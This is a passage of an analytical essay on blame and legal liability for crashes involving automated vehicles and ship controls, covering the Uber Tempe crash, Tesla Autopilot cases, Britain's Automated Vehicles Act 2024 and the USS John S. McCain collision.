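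| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The sensors worked, but the software failed to predict Herzberg's path. It based its predictions on an object's previous positions and a typical goal for that kind of object. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was to continue along it. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but the software kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the next lane.

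The software could have predicted that the pedestrian would cross there only if it had continuously classified her as one. Uber had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. Yet the company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for people crossing that way.

Uber also designed the system to suppress braking for one second after it detected an emergency, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, or for a very abrupt change in braking. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.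 Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which would have made the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

When the system registered the emergency, Herzberg was roughly 73 feet ahead, judging by the recorded speeds. Police tests showed that the car could brake at 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet. At Uber's limit of 0.71 g, it would have needed about 87 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so even at 0.92 g the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

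Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. On the previous lap, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The camera did not show what she was looking at, but she had put a phone there before setting off. Her streaming account was playing a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58.

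She told investigators that her own phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded events. The tablet's log shows that she was not using it. Her lawyers later said instead that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's staff messaging program on her work phone. If so, she was doing something connected with her job but still wasn't watching the road.

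### What an attentive driver could have done

At 44 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 97 feet before the brakes come on. Braking at 0.92 g, the car needs about 70 more feet to stop. The total is just under 170 feet, less than half the distance at which the radar first detected Herzberg.

That comparison is slightly unfair to a human driver. The car was still coming out of a curve 5.6 seconds before impact, and the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have been looking towards Herzberg. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was on the straight, 243 feet from where it hit her, and Herzberg was entering the lane next to it. A driver who reacted within 1.5 seconds from that point would have stopped with more than 70 feet to spare.

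The NTSB calculated that a driver had 1.9 seconds after reaching the straight to start braking hard. That figure seems cautious. It roughly matches the time left before impact minus the time needed to stop, but a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover at constant speed in the same time. A calculation based on distance gives the driver about 2.7 seconds.

Darkness does not explain the failure. The car's forward-facing video shows Herzberg only from about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away. The officer was looking for the colleague, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed Herzberg later, but still in time.

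However, Vasquez was supervising a car that was supposed to stop by itself, which complicates the NTSB's comparison with an attentive driver. Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something. A conscientious operator who saw Herzberg would first have had to judge whether the car was going to brake. With 2.7 seconds available and 1.5 needed to react, the operator would have had 1.2 seconds to make that judgment. That is much less time than a distance of 350 feet suggests, though it was probably still enough. Even braking too late to stop might have saved Herzberg, because a slower car would have given her more time to walk clear.

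An operator who relied on the car's alert could not have reacted in time. When it sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. Even without suppression, an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late for someone who needed 1.5 seconds to react.

Vasquez had some reason to expect more warning. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had disengaged with an audible alert, and she had taken the wheel three seconds later. That handoff worked because nothing urgent was happening.

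### The safeguards Uber removed

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them without driver input, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving an operator with a 1.5-second reaction time one second to brake.

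Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the system to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

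Uber and Volvo switched the system off because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting commands. Uber resolved the conflict by the time it resumed testing, nine months after the crash, by changing its radar frequency and working out with Volvo which system should take priority. Before these changes, it had tested on public roads with emergency braking that was in some respects worse than the Volvo's own. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how difficult the operators' job would be.

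Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until autumn 2017, one operator watched the road and another recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez began her training as the second operator and started working alone that October. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

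Uber said after the crash that the second employee had been there to handle data, not for safety. The press reported at the time that some employees had warned managers that staying alert alone would be harder. The NTSB agreed with the employees, noting that another person in the car could have spotted a hazard and would have reminded the driver of her duties, whereas the tablet required her to look away from the road occasionally.

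A colleague in the car would also have noticed a television show playing. Without one, the only check was the camera facing the driver, and supervisors rarely looked at its recordings. Uber could not document how often it made spot checks, and said it usually made them only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a recording of Vasquez before the crash. In the last quarter of 2017, Uber gave her a reward for her performance, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

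Uber made few checks on its operators, but between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the ban on phones, which should have worried it. Its policy treated phone use while operating a vehicle as a critical infraction, punishable by dismissal, but it dismissed only nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Because Uber did not check recordings systematically, nobody knows how many others it missed, or whether Vasquez was much worse than her colleagues.

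The repetitive work encouraged inattention. Vasquez had completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the system driving, a total of about 800 miles, and Uber's fleet had completed it about 50,000 times. If operators had looked away at a critical moment on only one trip in 10,000, it would have happened about five times.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, was also responsible for safety. Arizona did not require the company to submit a safety plan. For self-driving cars with a person inside, the state essentially required only that they follow existing law, so regulators, like Uber, were relying on the safety driver.

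### Probable cause and contributing factors

The NTSB ranks causes but does not assign blame, and a federal statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. It determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell phone". It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight.

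The evidence does not explain this ranking very well. An attentive operator would probably have prevented the death, but so would the Volvo's emergency braking in most of the simulations. According to a simulation Uber ran for investigators, its later software would also have prevented the death, by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. All three safeguards were missing that night, and none of their absences was obviously the main cause. The operator's failure differs from the others mainly in that it came last and a camera recorded it.

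The ranking is also hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own finding that her prolonged distraction was "a typical effect of automation complacency". If the effect is typical, the people who designed the job should have expected it. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human factors consultant Marc Green calls it inexplicable that the investigators recognised the inevitable loss of vigilance and then named Vasquez as the probable cause. He also objects to the term "automation complacency" because it places the fault in the person's mind. On his website, Visual Expert, Green criticises the Tempe police for ignoring the evidence that people who supervise self-driving cars perform much worse than people who drive.

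But "typical" is probably too strong. The research the NTSB cites shows that people monitor reliable automation badly, not that they typically put on a television show. The NTSB itself described the 26.5-second look as a clear example of "deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Someone whose attention drifts after half an hour has failed differently from someone who brings something else to watch, even if boredom caused both failures.

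Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, argued in a separate statement that both the operator and Uber had relaxed because the system worked. He said she looked at a phone 23 times in three minutes because she had made the same trip 73 times successfully, and that Uber removed the second operator because everything was going so well. Uber, however, had engineers and managers who could have studied the risk, and it decided how much depended on her.

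### The prosecution

Herzberg was the first person publicly blamed. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief, Sylvia Moir, told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the collision would have been difficult to avoid with or without a human driving, because Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Three months later, after obtaining the streaming records, Moir's department called the crash "entirely avoidable" and faulted Vasquez.

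The local prosecutor, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office, had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and that the police should investigate Vasquez further, as Fortune (2019) reported. The NTSB did not adopt its report on Uber's safety failings until that November.

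The case then went back to Maricopa County, where prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. The charge could have meant at least a year in prison, according to Scripps News' *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. On 28 July 2023, she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Reuters, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023; Superior Court of Arizona, *Sentencing Order*, 2023).

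The original charge, negligent homicide, means in Arizona causing a death by failing to perceive a serious risk, when that failure is a gross departure from reasonable care. The lesser charge, endangerment, means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, which involves knowing about the risk and disregarding it. Vasquez therefore admitted to a more culpable state of mind, but not to causing Herzberg's death. Her plea avoided a trial in which a jury would have had to consider how much of the death to attribute to her.

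She pleaded to what Arizona calls an undesignated felony, which a court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to Newsday. A full three-year term would have ended in July 2026. There appears to be no public report of how the probation ended or whether the court reclassified the offence.

Prosecutors said that Vasquez "was responsible for the operation of a vehicle", ABC 17 News reported. Their position resembles the pilot-in-command rule in American aviation. They treated the person in the driver's seat as the driver, although Uber's system was steering, accelerating and braking, and Uber had decided how the system would drive.

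Only Vasquez acquired a criminal record, and no Uber manager or engineer faced charges. The company settled with Herzberg's family, closed its Arizona test programme, laid Vasquez off and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. Its self-driving programme received a good deal of bad publicity, whereas Elish's account would predict that the technology would come out looking faultless.

Polk's conclusion about Uber was easier to defend in March 2019 than it is now. The NTSB later documented that the company had caught operators using phones, rarely checked for phone use, removed the second operator, and disabled the Volvo's emergency braking. It is at least arguable that this was a gross departure from reasonable care. A prosecutor would also have had to show that Uber's conduct caused the death despite Vasquez's own choice to look away. The Paris appeals court rejected a similar argument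 from Airbus, but it applied France's lower standard of negligence.

### Culpable distraction or predictable lapse

Vasquez can be blamed even if nobody can watch a reliable machine for hours without a break in concentration. She only had to refrain from watching a show at the wheel, which Uber's rules prohibited and Arizona law forbids. The show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so she did not put it on because that evening's trip had become monotonous. Her three weeks of training had covered the system's limitations, and she told investigators that operators routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks. An operator whose mind had wandered but whose eyes were on the road might well have noticed Herzberg in time.

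The argument that the lapse was predictable rests on how Uber set up the job over several months. It put people alone in cars at night, on a loop they had driven dozens of times, to watch for failures that seldom came. It knew that some of them used their phones. Uber recognised the danger, since it banned phones, but it hardly enforced the ban, which mainly ensured that the operator would be breaking a rule when something went wrong. Albert Morrison, one of Vasquez's lawyers, argued similarly at her sentencing that Uber should share the blame for leaving her without a second employee.

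Uber's changes after the crash support that argument. It put a second operator back in every car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down seven times for at least three seconds each. Such a system would probably have alerted her supervisor on the previous lap, when she looked down for 26.5 seconds.

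Both arguments are largely right, because a company can predict that some employees will break a rule without making any particular employee break it. Vasquez had a real choice about the phone, whereas the Air France pilots did not choose to be confused, and she deserves some blame for it. Uber deserves more because it had months to consider the risk, evidence that operators were breaking the rule, and remedies that it introduced within nine months of the death. "Moral crumple zone" therefore describes the outcome of the prosecution better than it describes Vasquez, who had more control than the term implies. It was fair to charge her with some crime, but prosecutors ruled out charging the company before the investigation into its conduct was complete.

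## Partly automated cars: Tesla drivers in court and the British law that shifts liability

Rafaela Vasquez was a trained employee paid to watch an experimental car. Most people who supervise a driving system are customers using their own cars, with no training beyond the manual and on-screen warnings. Tesla's Autopilot, the best-known system of this kind, steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

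In the United States, prosecutors and juries divide the blame for Autopilot crashes case by case. Great Britain has passed a law that decides much of this in advance, but only for cars that can drive without a person monitoring them.

### The Gardena prosecution

On 29 December 2019, a Tesla Model S left a freeway in Gardena, California, with Autopilot engaged. It continued onto a local street at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. In October 2021, prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partly automated car. Prosecutors had charged Vasquez a year earlier, but she was supervising a prototype meant to drive itself.

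Riad could have prevented the deaths by braking. *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*, published by The Truth About Cars, reports that a Tesla engineer testified that Riad had not braked and that the car's sensors had detected a hand on the steering wheel. Autopilot would not have stopped for the light, because Tesla did not release a feature that responds to traffic lights until 2020. Autopilot monitored a driver's attention through the steering wheel, so it could not detect whether someone with a hand on the wheel was looking at the road.

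Riad pleaded no contest. He faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge sentenced him to probation, with 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. Fortune (2023) reported that he was later ordered to pay $23,000 in restitution. In the same month as that order, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix the system that was supposed to keep Autopilot users attentive.

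Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told the Associated Press that Tesla's engineers arguably should have known that drivers would rely on the system too much. He and others had urged Tesla to limit Autopilot to freeways. Ford and General Motors mostly limited their own systems to freeways, and used infrared cameras to check that drivers were paying attention, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). A similar limit in Riad's car would have turned Autopilot off, or at least warned him, as he left the freeway.

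Riad's failure was therefore partly predictable, although any driver should notice that a freeway has ended. The criminal court could convict or acquit him and adjust his sentence, but it could not assign part of the fault to Tesla, which nobody had charged.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can divide fault by percentage, and one did so in a Florida case in August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a 2019 Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while bending to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). He hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly hurt. McGee settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family, so Tesla was the only defendant at trial.

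The plaintiffs argued that the car's design was defective because it lacked three safeguards:

- geofencing, which would have made Autopilot unavailable on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

Florida courts judge a design by what an ordinary consumer would expect and by whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Under both tests, they apply the technical knowledge available when the company made the product.

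According to Fortune (2025), Tesla said that the crash had "nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and blamed a distracted driver. McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports Tesla's appeal, gives the fullest public version of the argument in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*. The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, that the three safeguards were not standard in the industry, and that braking for objects outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

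The objection about false alarms is reasonable. Uber had suppressed emergency braking to avoid them, and federal regulators have investigated Teslas for unwanted braking. But the objection does not apply to the camera or the geofencing. General Motors had sold a system with both since 2017. That year, after an earlier fatal Autopilot crash, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the roads they were designed for and find better ways to check drivers' attention.

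Both safeguards could have worked without overriding McGee's foot on the accelerator. Geofencing would have left him driving by hand, and a camera could have warned him when he looked away. He might still have reached for the phone, as people do in ordinary cars, but he testified that he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle ahead, which suggests that Autopilot made him more willing to look down.

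The plaintiffs also blamed Tesla's marketing for that expectation. The judge's pretrial opinion allowing the case to go ahead cited a 2016 Tesla video stating that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. It later emerged that Tesla had staged the footage. The opinion also cited a prediction by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, said that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million*.

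According to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $42.6 million, which implies a total of $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million. Tesla therefore owes about 74% of all the money the jury awarded, although it was assigned only a third of the fault. McGee had already settled, so the jury's percentages did not determine what he paid. Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

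The division of fault seems defensible. McGee deserves a larger share of the blame than Vasquez did, because he was accelerating the car himself and no employer had given him a monotonous job. Tesla deserves a substantial share because it knew that drivers relied on Autopilot too much, and safeguards against this were already on sale.

Tesla filed a 71-page motion asking the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. It argued that the verdict contradicted "basic Florida tort law" and common sense, and that references to Musk's statements had misled the jury, Electrek (2026) reports. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce listed the appeal as pending in July, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

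Much of the appeal concerns the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, and stresses that the jury put most of the fault on the driver. According to Electrek, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The award is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the total, so the limit would reduce it only if the judges use Tesla's share.

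Other juries have reached different results. In 2023 a California jury cleared Tesla over the death of a driver, Micah Lee, after the company argued that he had been drinking and that there was no evidence that Autopilot was on (Fortune, 2023). Legislation could also limit manufacturers' liability. A Florida Senate bill would have done so for companies that make advanced driving systems, but it died in committee in March 2026.

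Experiments give some reason to worry about leaving these decisions to juries. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues described fatal crashes in cars with two drivers, one in primary control and one able to intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. If only one made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. If both did, participants blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human in the same role. The researchers warned that juries might therefore fail to regulate such cars properly, and suggested national legislation instead. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), Beckers and colleagues found that participants recognised that automation had made it harder for the driver to avoid the crash, but still put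 most of the blame on the driver. The *Benavides* jury also put most of the fault on the driver, but its punitive award shows that juries can be severe with a company too when they see its internal evidence and advertising.

### The British Automated Vehicles Act

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes liability depend on whether the government has authorised a car as self-driving. To qualify, the car must be able to travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. This requirement follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which concluded that people in self-driving cars should not have to monitor them. Autopilot does not qualify because its driver must watch the road, so anyone who uses it in Britain is still legally the driver.

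When an authorised car's self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". Under sections 46 to 52 of the Act, a user-in-charge is someone in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is not doing so. This person does not commit offences that arise from how the car drives, including speeding, running a red light and dangerous driving.

The user-in-charge must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat, according to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025). Users may look away from the road and use the car's built-in screen, but not a mobile phone. They are also liable for unpaid tolls, for illegal parking if they walk away from the car, and for bad driving if they deliberately tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to.

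Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person responsible for keeping the car safe and legal. If the car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the government can order the entity to fix the problem, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The government does not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

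While the car drives itself, the company takes on regulatory responsibility but not the driver's criminal liability. An official summary on the UK Parliament website describes the change more broadly, as a shift of legal responsibility to the company. Prosecutors can charge the company for misleading regulators about safety or ignoring their notices, but not simply because its car ran a red light. Victims can get compensation without proving that the company was at fault, because an earlier law, passed in 2018, requires the car's insurer to pay first and lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible.

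The Act's term for a handoff is a "transition demand", a signal telling the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. Regulations must ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who could legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the signal, including people with disabilities
- the period is long enough to prepare and take control
- the car keeps driving safely and legally during the period
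- the car gives another alert when the period ends
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The Act does not set the length of the period. A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping systems requires at least ten seconds, after which the car must bring itself to a safe stop. A newer draft UN regulation has no minimum and leaves manufacturers to justify the time they choose.

Most of this is not yet in force. By June 2026 the government had brought in some provisions on tampering, unsuitable parts and permits for automated passenger services, but not the authorisation scheme or the immunity, so no driver had yet been able to rely on that protection. The government cannot authorise any car until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. In June 2026 a transport minister, Simon Lightwood, announced in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles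 for automated vehicles* that the government planned to put the statement to Parliament in 2027. The law firm CMS expects the whole Act to be in force in the second half of that year.

### One red light under both systems

Suppose a car is driving itself when it drives through a red light and injures a cyclist. If it is a partly automated car in California or Florida, the law treats the person in the driving seat, who was supposed to be watching, as having run the light. Prosecutors can charge that person, as they charged Riad. The cyclist can sue both the driver and the manufacturer, and a jury may divide the fault between them several years later. The manufacturer's share will depend on the evidence about the car's design and marketing.

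In Britain, the result would be much the same for a partly automated car, except that a judge would normally decide a civil case. For an authorised self-driving car, the result would depend on when the car passed the light.

| Stage when the car passes the light | Who answers for it in Britain |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself and has not asked the user to take over | The company, even if the user was looking at the built-in screen |
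| The car has issued a transition demand, but time remains | The company |
| The time has run out and the user has not taken over | The user, unless the car failed to cope safely with the lack of response |
| The user has taken over | The user, unless the car's earlier driving caused the offence and a careful and competent driver could not have avoided it |

If a car drives through a red light because nobody has taken over, it has probably not coped safely, so the user would often have a defence even at the third stage.

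### Does the Act remove the crumple zone?

The Act largely removes the moral crumple zone while the car is driving itself. A user-in-charge does not have to do the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge criticised, so not watching the road is no longer a lapse. A court could not convict the user-in-charge for the car's driving, though newspapers could still blame them.

The user still faces some legal risk when the car hands back control. Once the transition period ends, a user who has not responded can be guilty of an offence without having touched the controls. The user must also prove that the period had not ended, unless there is evidence that the car failed to cope safely, in which case prosecutors must disprove it. Courts will probably settle such disputes using the car's data, so the outcome may depend on what the regulations require companies to record and share.

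Ten seconds is long by the standards of autopilot certification, but it may still be too short. In *Transition to manual* (2014), a driving-simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. People who seldom drive by hand may need longer. The Department for Transport has asked for evidence on whether users-in-charge need special training and whether the warning should vary from person to person.

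A user who takes over and then crashes keeps the immunity only if the car's earlier behaviour caused the offence and the user drove as well as "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". No court has yet decided whether "the circumstances" include the fact that the user was watching a film until eight seconds earlier. If they do not, courts could ignore how hard the handoff is and hold users to a standard that few people could meet. On balance, the Act makes the crumple zone much smaller and gives the user reasonable protection in what remains, provided that the regulations set a realistic transition period and require the car to stop safely by itself.

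Partly automated cars remain the larger problem, because the Act leaves their drivers fully liable. It may even give manufacturers a reason to keep a human supervisor, because a company that seeks authorisation takes on responsibility for how its car drives, while one that sells a similar system as driver assistance leaves most of that responsibility with the customer. The Act would make it a crime to market such a system in a way likely to confuse people into thinking the car can safely drive itself, but that offence is not yet in force either. In November 2026, Salisbury reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving the FSD rebrand aims to unlock Europe* that Tesla had renamed its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving, "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe. The new name describes the driver's role more accurately, but it does not make it easier for drivers to keep their attention on the road.

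## The USS John S. McCain collision: a captain punished after a steering console confused his crew

The captain of a US Navy ship has much more authority than a test driver or a Tesla owner. Captains train their crews, decide who stands watch and can overrule anyone on the bridge. In return, the Navy holds them responsible for everything that happens aboard.

On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died in the collision. Someone at the touchscreen console had moved control of the steering to the next station without realising, so the crew believed that the steering had failed when it was still working. The Navy charged the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, with negligent homicide, and he later pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty.

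### From the order to the collision

The McCain's crew steered with the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System, made by the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. The helmsman could control both steering and speed, or hand either to a sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the collision for ProPublica in 2019, explain that in the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved between stations only after the sailors at both pressed a button. In backup manual mode, another station could take the steering without the helmsman's agreement, so that sailors elsewhere in the ship could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

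Sanchez ordered backup mode at about 4:35 a.m., after another false alarm. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about the steering. He had discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex to use in crowded waters.

At 5:19, according to the U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, Sanchez noticed that the helmsman, Dakota Bordeaux, was struggling to hold course while adjusting the speed. Bordeaux had joined the Navy six months earlier and had steered the ship alone only six times. He was filling in while a colleague got something to eat. Sanchez told him to keep steering and hand control of the speed to Dontrius Mitchell at the lee helm.

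During the change, the steering moved to Mitchell's station as well. Bordeaux, Mitchell and the sailor supervising them all denied touching the relevant controls, and the Navy never established who had moved it. The rudder, which Bordeaux had been holding slightly to the right to stay on course, returned to the centre, and the ship began to drift left. Each man's screen showed which station had the steering, in green text a little larger than ordinary print, but neither noticed. At 5:20:39 Bordeaux called out that he had lost steering.

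A second mistake turned the drift into a sharp turn. The crew could link, or "gang", the throttles for the ship's two propeller shafts so that they changed speed together, but the transfer had unlinked them. When Sanchez ordered the ship to slow down, Mitchell unknowingly slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving at 20 knots for another 68 seconds, which swung the ship further left. Sanchez told investigators that he had stared in confusion at an indicator showing the rudder centred while the ship kept turning.

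An officer then ordered sailors at an emergency station in the stern to take over the steering. They did, but lost it within seconds because somebody on the bridge pressed an override button, mistakenly believing it sent control to the stern. By the time they regained it, the tanker was about half a minute away. It hit the McCain at 5:23:58, tearing a 28-foot hole in the hull. One sleeping compartment flooded in less than a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors inside escaped.

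### What Sanchez could have done

The NTSB also investigated this collision and concluded, in findings reproduced by PassageMaker, that the crew would probably have avoided it by pressing the override button on the bridge as soon as the steering seemed to fail. But many of the crew misunderstood what the button did. gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report* recounts the Navy's finding that nobody on the bridge, including Sanchez and his second-in-command, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. A lapse was therefore predictable once the confusion began.

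Sanchez had better opportunities earlier. His second-in-command, his navigator and his senior watch officer had all recommended calling up a larger, more specialised team in good time for the approach to port. He scheduled it for 6:00, although the ship entered the busy channel at 5:20, because he wanted his crew to have another hour of rest. He had heard how exhausted the sailors were on the USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer that had collided with a cargo ship two months before, killing seven. His worry was reasonable, and the NTSB found that the McCain's watchstanders, particularly Mitchell, were still acutely fatigued.

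Sanchez could also have divided steering and speed control between two sailors before reaching heavy traffic. The NTSB criticised the decision to rearrange the controls so close to other ships. But later that year, the Navy instructed every destroyer captain with this console to divide the two tasks whenever they used it. So Sanchez had the right idea but acted on it too late, with a crew that had hardly practised it. The bridge crew also didn't radio nearby ships to warn them that the ship had lost steering, although his standing orders required it.

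Sanchez's choice of backup mode is the most relevant evidence on whether commanders seek control. He distrusted the automation and wanted to direct the ship more closely. Backup mode let him do that, but it removed the safeguard that should have kept steering control from moving unnoticed. According to Miller and colleagues, neither Sanchez nor even the Navy clearly understood this danger. He had the authority to choose the mode but lacked the information to choose well, so his choice did not give him real control.

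### Who chose the console

The Navy bought the system so that as few as three people could navigate a destroyer from a bridge that might otherwise hold a dozen or more. It announced its first contract with Northrop Grumman in 2008, and by 2019 it had committed almost half a billion dollars to equipping more than 60 destroyers. Shipbuilders had considerable influence over bridge design because no Navy specification covered it, as Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, the officer in charge of the Navy's ship programmes, explained in USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

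The McCain received the console in 2016, before any other ship in the Navy's 7th Fleet, which operates from Japan. In January 2017 the system was crashing, and visiting technicians could not reproduce the fault. They told Sanchez that the potential for such failures was "inherent". By March, his officers had listed the system as a major problem. The ship had no technician with specialised training to maintain it, because senior officials had waived that requirement when staff were short. When the system failed, the crew usually restarted it.

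Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone responsible for developing or deploying the console. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman to install the improved version.

After the McCain and Fitzgerald collisions, the Navy dismissed or forced out five commanders senior to Sanchez, four of them admirals. These officers were in the chain of command that oversaw ships at sea, which did not include the people who had bought and designed the console.

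### How the Navy and the NTSB divided the causes

In its October 2017 report, the Navy named three causes: the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and knew too little about the steering and propulsion systems. It said that many of the decisions that led to the accident resulted from Sanchez's poor judgement, but that "no single person bears full responsibility".

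A broader Navy review that autumn was more critical of the equipment. It acknowledged "known vulnerabilities" in how the console transferred steering and thrust, and criticised designers for adding automation to save money without considering the effect on operators trained on older equipment. In 2019, a Navy spokesman still maintained that the system had not played a major role, and cited the crew's "complacency, indifference, non-compliance, overconfidence".

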